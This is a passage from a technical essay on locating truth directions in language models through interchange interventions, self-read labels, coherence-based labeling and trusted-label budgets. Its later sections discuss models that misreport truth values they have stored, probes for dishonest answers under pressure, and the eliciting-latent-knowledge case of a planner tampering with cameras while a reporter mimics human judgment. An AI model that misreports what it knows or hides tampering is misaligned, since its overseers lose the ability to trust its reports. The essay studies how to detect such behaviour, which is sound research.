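The flip target also assumes that the model treats a statement and its negation as opposites. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this on eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted "not" or a similar expression, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated the original answer, here "Madrid", in 37% to 71% of cases. They did so more often when they had been more confident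 in that answer.

These are open questions, which require the model to find a different answer. Judging a negated statement true or false may well be easier. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested that task with negated statements about geography. Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, but the models' answers did not separate them perfectly. OLMo 2 scored 0.80 and Apertus −0.88 on a sensitivity measure that is zero when answers don't distinguish true from false and negative when they reverse the two.

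A probe trained on simple affirmative statements also ranked the negated ones in the wrong order in both models, presumably because it tracked whether the city and country belonged together. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked them correctly. The study did not test whether individual answers followed this probe, so the association is a likely but unconfirmed explanation for the poor answers.

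For a model like these, $L_{\text{flip}}$ can be the wrong objective. If the model answers TRUE to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", even swapping the whole activation may leave the answer at TRUE. Training would then favor any direction that forces a change, possibly through a dormant route. The obvious remedy is to keep only pairs whose two statements get opposite answers from the unaltered model. Unlike the correctness filter, this filter needs no truth labels, but it also keeps pairs where the model gets both answers wrong.

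Yoon and colleagues' causal experiments suggest that a polarity direction, the rival to a truth direction, does exist. In Gemma 3 12B, inserting "not" moved the activation at the end of the prompt in much the same direction whatever the question, with an average cosine similarity of up to 0.85 to the mean change. Subtracting that mean change in the middle layers restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Yoon and colleagues call this direction the negation signal. Later layers use it to suppress one answer and promote another, though the signal itself does not contain a particular answer.

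Such a signal need not depend on the word "not". *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that probes in the middle layers of multilingual models could identify polarity perfectly. Its intervention also flipped the output in 30 of 44 Chinese examples that expressed negation through a prefix or an antonym. Replacing "larger" with "smaller" to avoid polarity may therefore bring some of it back, so reversing the order of the two numbers is safer.

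### Reading the target from the model

With a self-read label, the investigator does not need to find logically related statements, because any statement the model can answer will do as a source. Muratore and Mathis developed this approach in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, published in November 2026. The investigator provides a list of possible answers and a rule for moving between them, and the language model supplies the rest of the high-level model.

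The answer list has one entry for each value of the variable. For truth, it could be TRUE and FALSE. The investigator runs the unaltered model on a prompt $x$ and measures the probability of each entry $o_i$, then divides by the total:

$$q_i(x) = \frac{p(o_i \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_j p(o_j \mid x)$$

If the model gives TRUE a probability of 0.6 and FALSE a probability of 0.2, the total $Z$ is 0.8 and the reading $q$ is (0.75, 0.25). A low $Z$ suggests that the list omits what the model would write.

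The transport rule specifies what the base's reading should become after the swap. Under the simplest rule, the target is the source's reading, $q(s)$. Under a more selective rule, the base keeps its own reading when its question doesn't depend on the swapped variable. The flip objective also fits this scheme, with a rule that reverses the base's reading. Training puts the prompts into random pairs and adjusts the swapped subspace until the altered model's reading is close to the target.

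Because the entries correspond to values of the variable, the same value can have different names in the base and the source. Suppose the base prompt uses the ordinary rule and the source prompt uses the reversed one, "answer FALSE if the statement is true". The investigator lists the source's answers as FALSE for true and TRUE for false. If the model answers FALSE to the source statement "The city of Toronto is in Canada", the investigator reads the answer as "true" and sets the target for the base to TRUE. Such a pair separates truth from the output word without a trusted label.

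The same trick works for an instruction to lie, as long as the model obeys it and the investigator knows about it. It doesn't work for a lie that the prompt doesn't mention. The model must also be able to use an unusual answer code, which smaller models often can't do. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) compared models' verdicts with benchmark labels when "No" meant "correct". Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.479, about the same as guessing, while Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.802. When the digit 0 meant "correct", Llama's score rose to 0.754. A self-read label can therefore change with the wording of the answers even when the question stays the same.

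### Science questions with the correct answers withheld

None of Muratore and Mathis's experiments concerns the truth of statements, but one comes fairly close. It used four-choice school science questions, for which no short program can find the correct answer. They trained a 16-dimensional subspace at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B on 2,241 questions, including those the model answered wrongly. They then swapped the subspace between 589 pairs of new questions and checked whether the altered model gave its original answer to the source question. In 111 of these pairs, the model had answered the source question wrongly.

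They compared four training targets. The first is the model's full distribution over the four options. The second keeps the model's top option and its probability but splits the remaining probability evenly among the other three. The third keeps only the top option. The fourth is the correct answer, or gold label.

| Training target | Follows the source's own answer, all pairs | Follows it when that answer is wrong | Benchmark score |
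|---|---|---|---|
| Model's full distribution | 94.8% | 85.9% | 70.03% |
| Top option and its probability | 95.2% | 84.7% | 69.95% |
| Top option only | 92.9% | 79.3% | 68.27% |
| Gold label | 92.4% | 72.1% | 71.45% |
| No swap | 25.6% | 30.6% | – |

On the 111 pairs with a wrong source answer, self-read distributions beat gold labels by 13.8 percentage points. When the model's top option replaces its full distribution, the gap falls to 7.2 points, so nearly half of the original gap comes from recording the model's confidence. The standard deviations across the three training runs were 3.9 points for the model's top option and 5.6 for gold labels. The evidence that the source of the label matters is therefore weaker than the 13.8-point gap suggests.

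Even the subspace trained on gold labels usually transferred the model's wrong answer. This makes sense because gold labels only influence which subspace training selects. They can't add a correct answer to the source activation if the model never computed one.

Measuring whether the output follows the source's own answer favors self-read labels almost by definition. The benchmark score instead compares the output with the correct counterfactual answer, on pairs the model already answers correctly, and gold labels scored slightly higher on it. Muratore and Mathis argue that an interchange tests the model's state, while a gold label on a question the model answered wrongly describes the task. This argument is good if the model's answer reflects its state.

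Self-read labels also remove the need for a correctness filter. Muratore and Mathis measured the effect of dropping the filter on an easier multiple-choice task whose prompts state the relevant fact, such as that coconuts are brown. Gemma-2-2B answered 383 of the 440 training questions correctly, and training on all 440 instead of only those 383 lowered the benchmark score from 90.24% to 89.34%. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, which answered 360 correctly, the score fell from 99.57% to 97.78%, but the unfiltered runs varied by about three points. On Gemma's unfiltered questions, gold labels reached only 87.59%, less than labels from the model's own distribution.

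Both models answered more than four-fifths of these questions correctly, so the filter had little to remove. The method did worse where the model's distribution was less informative. In a task about the attributes of cities, the model's top prediction for the continent was correct on only 43.8% of prompts, and the method did worse than DAS for every attribute and model. The same could happen with statements a model is unsure about, because a target of 52% TRUE and 48% FALSE provides little training signal.

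### Copying outputs and steering towards honesty

Concept DAS (CDAS) also takes its target from the model, but it copies the probabilities of words instead of the values they stand for. It trains the altered model's distribution on the base to match the unaltered model's distribution on the source. *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering* (Bao, 2026) explains why copying probabilities makes CDAS a steering method and not a way to locate variables.

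In Bao's example, the base question has options A, B, C and D, with C correct, and the source question has options E, F, G and H, with F correct. Swapping the position of the correct option should make the model answer B, the second option in the base. But B isn't an option in the source, so the unaltered model gives it almost no probability there, and the copied distribution provides little information about the right target.

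The benchmark results follow this pattern. In Gemma-2-2B on the science questions, CDAS averaged 93% across layers for the answer letter, compared with 88% for DAS. For the position of the correct option, CDAS averaged 42% and DAS 76%. CDAS also did slightly worse than DAS on the carried digit in addition problems. When the target is a truth direction, copying words is harmless if the base and source use the same answer rule, but if the source used the reversed rule, training would make the direction carry the word FALSE.

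*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) uses even less human input. It inserts "honest" or "dishonest" into otherwise identical prompts, such as "You are honest. What is the capital of France?" The difference between the two activations provides a reference axis. Training then adjusts the model's weight matrices through a control, so that setting it to +1 or −1 shifts activations in opposite directions along this axis. Penalties keep the text coherent and the changes in preference properly ordered. Clark used 800 such pairs and labeled none of the model's outputs.

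On 1,360 moral dilemmas, this flipped 29.9% of the Gemma-3-1B answers it was meant to affect, compared with 10.0% for a simple prompt, and 1.9% went the wrong way. But it also flipped 47.0% of the answers to control questions about things like arithmetic and favorite colors, which should have stayed the same, so it changes more than honesty. Clark also needs a small validation set to find out which setting makes the model more honest, since the training doesn't determine it.

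The two prompts in an AntiPaSTO pair differ in what they tell the model to be, but the facts are the same in both. A direction learned from them can therefore succeed without encoding whether any statement is true. It may still be useful for changing how a model behaves, which was Clark's aim.

### Labels chosen because they fit together

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) produces labels that may be better than the model's first answers. The method comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* and treats labeling as a search for a set of answers that support one another. Let $D$ be a set of statements $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$. ICM looks for labels that maximize

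$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures how well a pretrained model predicts each label after seeing all the other examples with their labels. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both labeled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the contradiction term, giving every statement the same label could score well, because each label would be easy to predict.

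There are too many possible labelings to try them all, so ICM starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. It then repeatedly picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on. The search can revisit examples, so it can correct early mistakes.

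The test was whether a model fine-tuned on these labels would do as well as one fine-tuned on better-supported labels.

| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% |

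ICM's results are impressive, especially on TruthfulQA, where the untrained Llama model was right only about 60% of the time and CCS reached 63%. ICM's search may not be essential, though. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared ICM with simpler label-free methods. One of these asks the model to label examples, puts those labels in the next prompt and repeats. The paper reports that this method produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute.

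ICM labels could also supply the targets for counterfactual pairs. The investigator would label the sources with ICM and train the direction so that a source labeled true produces TRUE. Unlike ordinary self-read labels, ICM labels for a chat model could come from the pretrained model it was built from, so they would not depend on what the chat model learned to say during later training. The two models would still share any misconceptions picked up from the pretraining text.

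The errors in such labels are unlikely to be random. When the ICM researchers randomly corrupted correct labels to match ICM's accuracy exactly, the model learned less from them than from ICM's labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task. This agreement helps in describing the model's state, but it makes truth harder to separate from a rival, because a direction that represents the rival may reproduce the same errors.

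Searching for coherent labels also depends on the target concept being salient to the model. The researchers built pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect mentions of the sun with quality.

Some features may be more salient than truth, though truth is surely more salient than a fondness for the sun. Canavan and colleagues tested several kinds of probe and the repeated-prompting method, which takes less compute than ICM, on statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When the prompt asked for factual correctness, nearly all of the methods tracked political leaning more closely than correctness. In another test, which mixed mathematics with political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions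 as about the mathematics. A method could likewise give the Europa statement an equally confident label that isn't based on any knowledge.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies ICM to survey answers from people with different outlooks, where the aim is to reproduce opinions rather than recover facts. Models accepted exactly one of two opposing options more often when given ICM labels as examples than when given people's real answers. A coherent set of labels can evidently consist of opinions as well as facts. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) adds that the procedure as a whole is semi-supervised, even though the search for coherent labels is unsupervised.

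### When the model misreports what it has stored

The main objection to self-read labels is that they favor the wrong direction when the model's answers differ from the truth values it has stored. Suppose a model stores the correct value for 100 statements but misreports 20 of them, perhaps because it repeats popular misconceptions. Self-read labels then match the model's answer in all 100 cases but the truth in only 80. A direction that carries the planned answer scores 100% and one that carries the stored truth value scores 80%, so training will select the direction for the planned answer.

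Now suppose the model stores the wrong truth value for 20 of the 100 statements and reports every stored value accurately. Self-read labels then match the stored values, so a direction that carries those values scores 100% with self-read labels but only 80% with trusted labels.

In general, a model both makes honest errors and misreports values it has stored correctly, as in the earlier example of the correctness filter. Suppose that among 100 statements it makes $h$ honest errors and misreports $m$ correct stored values. With self-read labels, the stored-value direction scores $100 - m$ and the planned-answer direction scores 100. With trusted labels, they score $100 - h$ and $100 - h - m$, respectively.

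| Honest errors | Misreports | Labels | Stored-value direction | Planned-answer direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Self-read | 80% | 100% |
| 0 | 20 | Trusted | 100% | 80% |
| 20 | 0 | Self-read | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 0 | Trusted | 80% | 80% |
| 15 | 5 | Self-read | 95% | 100% |
| 15 | 5 | Trusted | 85% | 80% |

With trusted labels, the stored-value direction scores higher than the other direction whenever there are any misreports, even if honest errors lower both scores. With self-read labels, it scores lower by the same margin. For an honest model the two directions tie, and self-read labels, unlike trusted labels, don't pull the training towards values that the model never stored. This is probably the better way to understand the science-question result. But the model's own answers contain no information about $m$, so an investigator can't use them to find out whether self-read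 labels are safe.

The objection also applies to negation pairs. If a model misreports both a statement and its negation, its answers are still opposites, so both directions flip the answer and the loss can't separate them. ICM may do better if the misreports don't fit the rest of the labels, but a systematic misconception could fit them very well.

A model's answers can differ from the truth values it stores without any intent to deceive. The two base models in *Represented but misread* answered negated statements badly, although a probe separated the true ones from the false ones without error. For the Apertus model, self-read labels on these statements would have been worse than guessing. The researchers could see this only because they had truth labels for scoring both the probe and the answers. Nobody has made this comparison on the 111 science pairs, so some of Gemma's wrong answers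 may also be misreports, and a swap that reproduced them would still have counted as a success.

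## How many trusted labels the search needs

A model's own answers can't reveal whether it misreports what it has stored, so the investigator needs some statements that somebody has checked. The number depends on what the labels are for. A handful is enough to decide which end of a finished direction means "true". Choosing among a few candidate directions takes between ten and a thousand or so, and certifying that a direction works takes several hundred for each kind of statement. For learning a direction from scratch, theoretical estimates range from a few dozen to a few million, and most published experiments use a number in between.

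### Labels and pairs

From only 40 labeled statements, 20 true and 20 false, an investigator can build 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered training pairs, because any statement can be the source and any of the other 39 the base. In 800 of these pairs the truth values differ, so the swap should flip the answer of a model that answers correctly. In the other 760 the answer should stay the same.

Now suppose one of the 40 labels is wrong. The counterfactual answer depends only on the source's truth value, so the error gives a wrong target in all 39 pairs in which that statement is the source, and in none of the pairs in which it is the base. That makes 2.5% of the targets wrong, the same as the share of wrong labels, so pairing doesn't raise the error rate. But the 39 wrong targets all agree. If they were scattered over many sources, correct targets for the same sources would outvote them. Here, every pair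 with that source teaches the same mistake. (The correctness filter can help by accident. If the model answers the statement correctly, its answer disagrees with the wrong label, and the filter removes the statement.)

Correct labels have a similar limit. Pairing one source with many bases adds some information, because a swap can fail on account of the base. Suppose the source, the base and their particular combination contribute variances $\sigma_s^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ to the success of a swap. If every one of $n_s$ sources meets every one of $n_b$ bases, the measured accuracy has variance

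$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n_b} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_s n_b}$$

For example, suppose swaps succeed 90% of the time, which gives a total variance of 0.09, and each of the three contributions is a third of that. Forty pairs that share no statements then have a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. Combining the same 40 sources with 1,000 bases, which need no labels, makes 40,000 pairs and lowers the standard error to 2.8 points. Adding more bases cannot lower it below 2.7 points.

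Labels can also depend on each other. In Marks and Tegmark's data, each atlas entry supplies a true and a false statement about a city, and adding "not" to each supplies two more. About 3,000 labeled statements therefore rest on about 750 facts. An atlas error about one city would mislabel both the supposedly true statement and its negation.

### Which end means "true"

Training a direction without labels does not determine which end stands for truth. If the direction sorts statements perfectly, one trusted label is enough to identify the true end. If it sorts 90% of them correctly, a single label gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, a majority vote of three labels 2.8% of the time, and a vote of five 0.9%. If it sorts 70% correctly, which is close to the average for CCS, a majority vote of 15 labels is wrong about 5% of the time.

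These probabilities are exact only if the labeled statements are a random sample of the statements the investigator cares about. Poulis and colleagues found layers of Llama-3.1-8B in which a probe trained on affirmative statements reversed the truth values of negated ones. An investigator who labeled only five affirmative statements there would have chosen the wrong end of the direction for negated ones, so it is safer to label a few of each kind.

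In a follow-up to CCS, the research group EleutherAI tested a baseline that uses labels only to orient a direction. The baseline takes the differences between the activations of statements and their negations, and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. The test used models that answer truthfully when the prompt mentions "Alice" and make systematic errors when it mentions "Bob". Averaged over layers, the baseline scored 0.611 on the "Bob" prompts, where 0.5 is chance. The difference in means, which uses labels to compute the direction itself, scored 0.63, and the best mixture of criteria scored 0.648. Using labels for more than orientation therefore added little here, but none of the methods did well, and EleutherAI judged the project largely unsuccessful.

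### Choosing among candidates

An investigator may have several candidate directions, perhaps from different random starts. In the best case, one of them sorts every statement correctly and the investigator can always find a statement on which the remaining candidates split evenly. Each label then eliminates half of them, so ten labels are enough for 1,000 candidates. The investigator can find these statements without labels by reading every candidate's value on unlabeled text, and then needs to check only the statements on which the candidates disagree.

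Real candidates all make some mistakes, so the investigator has to compare their accuracies. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far an average over independent trials is likely to stray. If $p$ is the true interchange accuracy and $\hat{p}$ the accuracy on $n$ independent pairs, then

$$P(|\hat{p} - p| \geq \varepsilon) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With $k$ candidates, the chance that any of the $k$ measurements is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $k$ times as large. Keeping it below $\delta$ requires

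$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

The next table gives the number of pairs for a margin of five percentage points ($\varepsilon = 0.05$) at 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$).

| Candidates | Independent pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 738 |
| 10 | 1,199 |
| 96 | 1,651 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 |

The number of pairs needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, so a thousandfold increase in candidates less than triples it. These figures are upper bounds, and some choices need less precision. For example, an investigator who wants a direction within 20 points of the best of ten can use a margin of ten points, which takes 300 pairs.

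Searching over layers and tokens also means choosing among candidates. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* used between 52 and 96 training runs for each combination of model and variable, so the table has a row for 96. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* compared three random starts on 256 tuning pairs. The formula gives a margin of nearly ten points for that comparison, but the selected interventions scored only 3.1% and 9.4% on those pairs, so the choice of start hardly mattered.

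An alternative is to fix all the settings beforehand. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, did this for their main results, because someone with a handful of confirmed examples of dishonesty has too few to set any aside for tuning.

### Learning a direction from scratch

Suppose 40 activations are labeled and each has 4,096 entries. Unless the activations happen to be linearly dependent, some direction can produce any chosen set of readings for them, so a probe can fit random labels as perfectly as true ones. A direction trained on swaps is more constrained because it also has to change the model's answers. Held-out pairs are still needed, however, because DAS learned arbitrary outputs in experiments by Arora and colleagues.

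The number of labels needed depends more on how many dimensions the activations vary substantially in than on the 4,096 entries in each activation vector. One measure of this effective dimension is the total variance divided by the variance along the most variable direction. If ten directions each have a variance of 1 and the other 4,086 each have a variance of 0.001, the effective dimension is about 14.

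For the difference in means, the dependence is easy to work out. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the average activations of true and false statements, and let $V$ be the total variance within each group. With $n$ labels, half of them true, each average has an error variance of $2V/n$, and the two errors add up. The angle $\theta$ between the estimated and the true direction is then roughly given by

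$$\cos^2\theta \approx \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2 + 4V/n}$$

Suppose the two averages lie two standard deviations apart, measured along the most variable direction, and the investigator wants an angle of at most 26 degrees. This takes about 4.3 labels per effective dimension, which is about 60 labels at an effective dimension of 14 and about 17,500 if all 4,096 dimensions varied equally. These estimates are for invented activations and apply only to the difference in means. No comparable formula is available for DAS.

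A worst-case bound is much higher, because learning a direction means choosing from a very large set of candidates. In $d$ dimensions, $21^d$ candidates are enough to have one within 0.1 of every direction of length 1. Putting $k = 21^d$ into the earlier formula gives about 9,300 pairs for $d = 14$ and 2.5 million for $d = 4{,}096$. With that many pairs, training accuracy reliably indicates true accuracy for every candidate at once. Fitting several directions multiplies $d$, and therefore the bound, by roughly their number.

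In practice, a search can need far fewer pairs than such bounds suggest. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis fitted 16 directions in Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries. The worst-case formula gives about 22 million pairs, but they reached an interchange accuracy of about 91% with 383 prompts. Presumably the activations vary in far fewer than 2,304 dimensions, and training tries only a small share of the possible sets of directions. Wu and colleagues saw something similar with Boundless DAS, which learns how many dimensions a variable needs. Successful searches ended up using 5% to 10% of the activation's dimensions, or about 200 to 400, and accuracy held steady as that number shrank.

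If a random share $q$ of the labels is wrong, the difference between the two averages shrinks to $1 - 2q$ times its size, and the search needs about $1/(1-2q)^2$ times as many labels. That is 1.2 times as many at an error rate of 5%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%, the error rate of the human annotators in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Systematic errors are worse because they shift the direction towards the pattern in the errors, and adding more labels with the same errors doesn't correct the shift.

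### Measured learning curves

Most existing measurements are for probes. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that models know but don't state, trained a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. With 1,000 training questions it did nearly as well as with 2,000. This suggests the probe's performance had leveled off by then, though it doesn't show how few questions would have been enough.

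Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes with only 1 to 150 examples of the rarer class. One task was to detect when Llama-3.3-70B gives a dishonest answer under pressure, on questions it answers correctly when asked neutrally. They compared balanced training sets with sets that always contained 340 honest examples, and scored the probes by how often they ranked a dishonest example above an honest one. The extra honest examples raised the best probes' scores by an average of 0.055 when there were one to ten dishonest examples, but by only 0.007 when there were 50 to 150. Datasets of true and false statements are seldom this unbalanced, but datasets of honest answers and lies a model tells of its own accord could be.

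They also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam emails modeled on a few real ones. Doubling the number of examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real emails. Generating ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, perhaps because they learned the generated emails' style. Variations on a few labeled examples seem to help up to a point, much as reusing a source with new bases does. In the same study, probes on larger models tended to need fewer examples.

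A more flexible probe can perform worse than a simpler one trained on the same labels. Adarsh and colleagues trained four types of probe on the same 80% of their statements, and a small neural network did worse than both logistic regression and a linear support vector machine.

None of these curves is for a direction trained on swaps. Apparently nobody has published a curve of interchange accuracy against the number of truth labels.

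### What the pairing is worth

The nearest substitute is a November 2026 experiment in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. Its variable was the position of the correct option in a four-choice question, not truth, and each prompt stated the fact needed to answer. A list of counterfactual pairs supplies a source for each base and the correct answer after the swap. Muratore and Mathis varied these two separately at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B and averaged the results over three training runs.

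| Source for each base | Target | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From the pair list | Correct answer | 91.40% |
| Same sources, shuffled | Correct answer | 90.06% |
| From the pair list | Model's own reading | 89.94% |
| Same sources, shuffled | Model's own reading | 89.87% |
| Drawn from the 108 base prompts | Model's own reading | 84.24% |
| Drawn from all 383 eligible prompts | Model's own reading | 90.84% |

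Shuffling the sources among the bases lowered accuracy by 1.34 points when the targets were correct answers and by 0.07 points when they were the model's own readings. One test pair is worth about 0.8 points, so both differences amount to less than two pairs. Small differences are expected if the target depends only on the source. Shrinking the pool of sources lowered accuracy much more. When the sources came from the same 108 prompts as the bases, accuracy was 5.63 points lower than with the shuffled list. Drawing them from all 383 prompts brought accuracy back to within 0.56 points of full supervision, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

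In a separate comparison, the researchers gave DAS and the unpaired method the same number of training updates and examples. DAS scored 91.70% with the benchmark's pairs. The unpaired method scored between 89.03% and 92.00%, depending on how it treated probability outside the four options.

People building truth pairs would probably gain more from adding new sources than from matching each source to a base. However, the 383 prompts are limited evidence about how many labels are needed. The correctness filter selected them, so correct answers did play a part. They also come from a set of 440 prompts, while the benchmark has only 110 training questions for this task. The 440 are therefore presumably four versions of each question, so the larger pool added more new versions than new questions.

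The test set has the same structure. Its 122 pairs apparently come from 50 questions. In 50 of the pairs, the base and source differ only in the position of the answer. All the trained subspaces in the matched comparison got these 50 pairs right, so their accuracy differed only on the other 72.

### Certifying the result

Certifying a direction means confirming the accuracy its developer reports on pairs that weren't used for training or selection. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 pairs are enough to estimate one direction's accuracy to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. The pairs must be independent, so each needs its own source, which requires 738 trusted labels for the sources and none for the bases. With only 40 labeled sources, the margin is 21 points.

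The bound is cautious because it holds whatever the true accuracy is. If the accuracy is near 90%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of five points with about 139 pairs. A direction that never fails needs even fewer pairs. If its true accuracy were below 95%, it would pass 59 independent pairs in a row less than 5% of the time, so 59 successes out of 59 are enough to certify an accuracy of at least 95%.

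The search needs more labels if some kinds of pairs, such as those with lying sources, must be reported separately. If the investigator wants a five-point margin for each of four groups, with 95% confidence in all four together, the bound is 1,016 pairs per group, or 4,064 labels. Wrong labels widen the margin, by up to two points if 2% are wrong.

A certificate applies only to the kinds of pairs sampled for it. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether DAS directions transfer to new kinds of sentences. They used seven constructions like "I know who the man liked", in which "who" stands far from its usual place after the verb. They trained directions on all but one construction and tested them on the one omitted, with 400 sentences per construction. The directions transferred clearly better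 to the omitted construction than to control tasks, but apparently did not transfer between sentences with one clause and sentences with two. A similar test for truth could train on statements about cities and numbers and hold out chemistry or negated statements for the final test.

Wu and colleagues give a good reason for such tests. They also ran Boundless DAS on a language model with random weights, which couldn't do the price task. Boundless DAS still found places with an interchange accuracy of up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%). In some cases it had found a direction that pushed the model towards answering "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them. Accuracy for this model fell to zero when they changed the price range, the surrounding text or the answer words. For Alpaca, the same changes reduced accuracy little or not at all.

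### Budgets in published work

The next table lists the trusted labels researchers have used. The last column applies Hoeffding's inequality to the size of the test set, treating every item as an independent pair scored right or wrong. Some of the studies measure something else, so the column is only a common basis for comparison.

| Work | Variable | For fitting | For testing | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
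| Geiger and colleagues (original DAS) | Steps in a toy task | 24,000 or 10,000 examples | – | – |
| Wu and colleagues (Boundless DAS) | Price limits | 20,000 pairs | 1,000 pairs | ±4 |
| Mueller and colleagues (MIB) | Answer position, colors | 110 questions | 50 questions | ±19 |
| | Answer position, science | 2,251 questions | 1,188 questions | ±4 |
| | Carried digit | 34,400 sums | 1,000 sums | ±4 |
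| | Attributes of cities | 100,000 prompts | 1,000 prompts | ±4 |
| *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* | Carried digit | 1,024 pairs | 64 pairs | ±17 |
| *Programmable Semantic Interventions* | Answer position, science | 2,241 questions | 589 pairs | ±6 |
| *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* | Grammar | At most 400 pairs | 100 pairs | ±14 |
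| Marks and Tegmark | Truth, cities | About 1,200 statements | 354 statements | ±7 |
| | Truth, number comparisons | About 1,600 statements | 354 statements | ±7 |
| *Inside-Out* | Correctness of answers | 2,000 questions | – | – |

The large numbers of labels used in these studies are little evidence of how many a search needs, because a program or a template supplied most of them and the researchers had no reason to use fewer. The number of pairs also doesn't reliably predict whether a search will succeed when the variable changes. In the multilingual study, 100 training steps with four pairs each were enough to find directions that worked across languages. A search for the carried digit failed with 1,024 pairs, though the model may not have such a variable.

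The truth studies in the table fit their directions without swaps. Marks and Tegmark compared the difference in means with other methods on the same statements, but not with DAS. So it is unclear whether training on swaps makes better use of a small set of truth labels than the difference in means, which requires no training.

A fairly small experiment could settle this. It would fit both kinds of direction to 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 640 labeled statements, and test every direction on the same 738 pairs. This would take 1,378 labels, slightly fewer than the number of affirmative city statements, although the statements wouldn't all be independent because there are two per city.

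## Does the need for labels bring back the supervision bottleneck?

Researchers began looking for truth directions because of questions that people can't answer, so a method that needs people's answers seems to defeat its own purpose. The objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Searching for a direction by swaps requires knowing what the model should answer after each swap.
2. That answer depends on whether the source statement is true.
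3. The source's truth value has to come from outside the model.
4. For the questions that matter most, nobody outside the model has the answer.
5. So the search works only on questions for which nobody needs it.

A swap needs an expected answer, because without one it shows only that the output changed. That answer doesn't always have to come from the source's truth value. A statement and its negation should get opposite answers whatever the facts are, but any consistent set of beliefs passes that test as well as the truth does. If the model is honest, its own answers can serve as labels, but an investigator who could assume honesty would have much less reason to look for a truth direction. If the aim is to catch a model that misreports what it has stored, the first three premises hold. The fourth is true of many questions, though some get answers later, such as whether a forecast comes true.

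The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that a direction learned from answerable questions fails on unanswerable ones. The existing premises require labels for the sources, but the sources don't have to be the questions that matter. An investigator can train on statements about cities and then take the direction's reading for the statement about life on Europa. Experiments on language models can at least partly test whether the direction fails in such cases.

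Any measuring instrument raises the same issue. Someone who checks a mercury thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water can use it for temperatures nobody has measured, as long as the mercury keeps behaving the same way. At about −39 °C the mercury freezes, and no check between 0 and 100 °C would have revealed this.

### Easy statements and the human simulator

There is some evidence that a model trained on poor labels can become more accurate than the labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker, GPT-2-level model. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* explains that this measure is 0 if the student does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it reaches its own ceiling. For example, if the teacher is right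 60% of the time and the student's ceiling is 90%, a student that recovers half of the gap is right 75% of the time.

People's errors may be harder for a model to avoid copying than GPT-2's. A model trained on human text has learned to predict what people say, including their mistakes, so it could learn to reproduce the labelers' beliefs instead of the truth.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where this would be dangerous. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, and a planning program picks actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model's predictions depend on information about the tampering, so the investigator trains a reporter, an added component that answers questions about what is really happening. The reporter can only be trained on questions whose answers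 people can check. A reporter that translates the model's own information answers those questions correctly, but so does a human simulator, a reporter that predicts what a person watching the cameras would say. The human simulator gives wrong answers when the cameras mislead people, and in those cases people can't supply correct labels either.

Cleaning up the labels doesn't solve this. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training on answers without any mistakes rewards a model equally for telling the truth and for saying what the questioner thinks is true.

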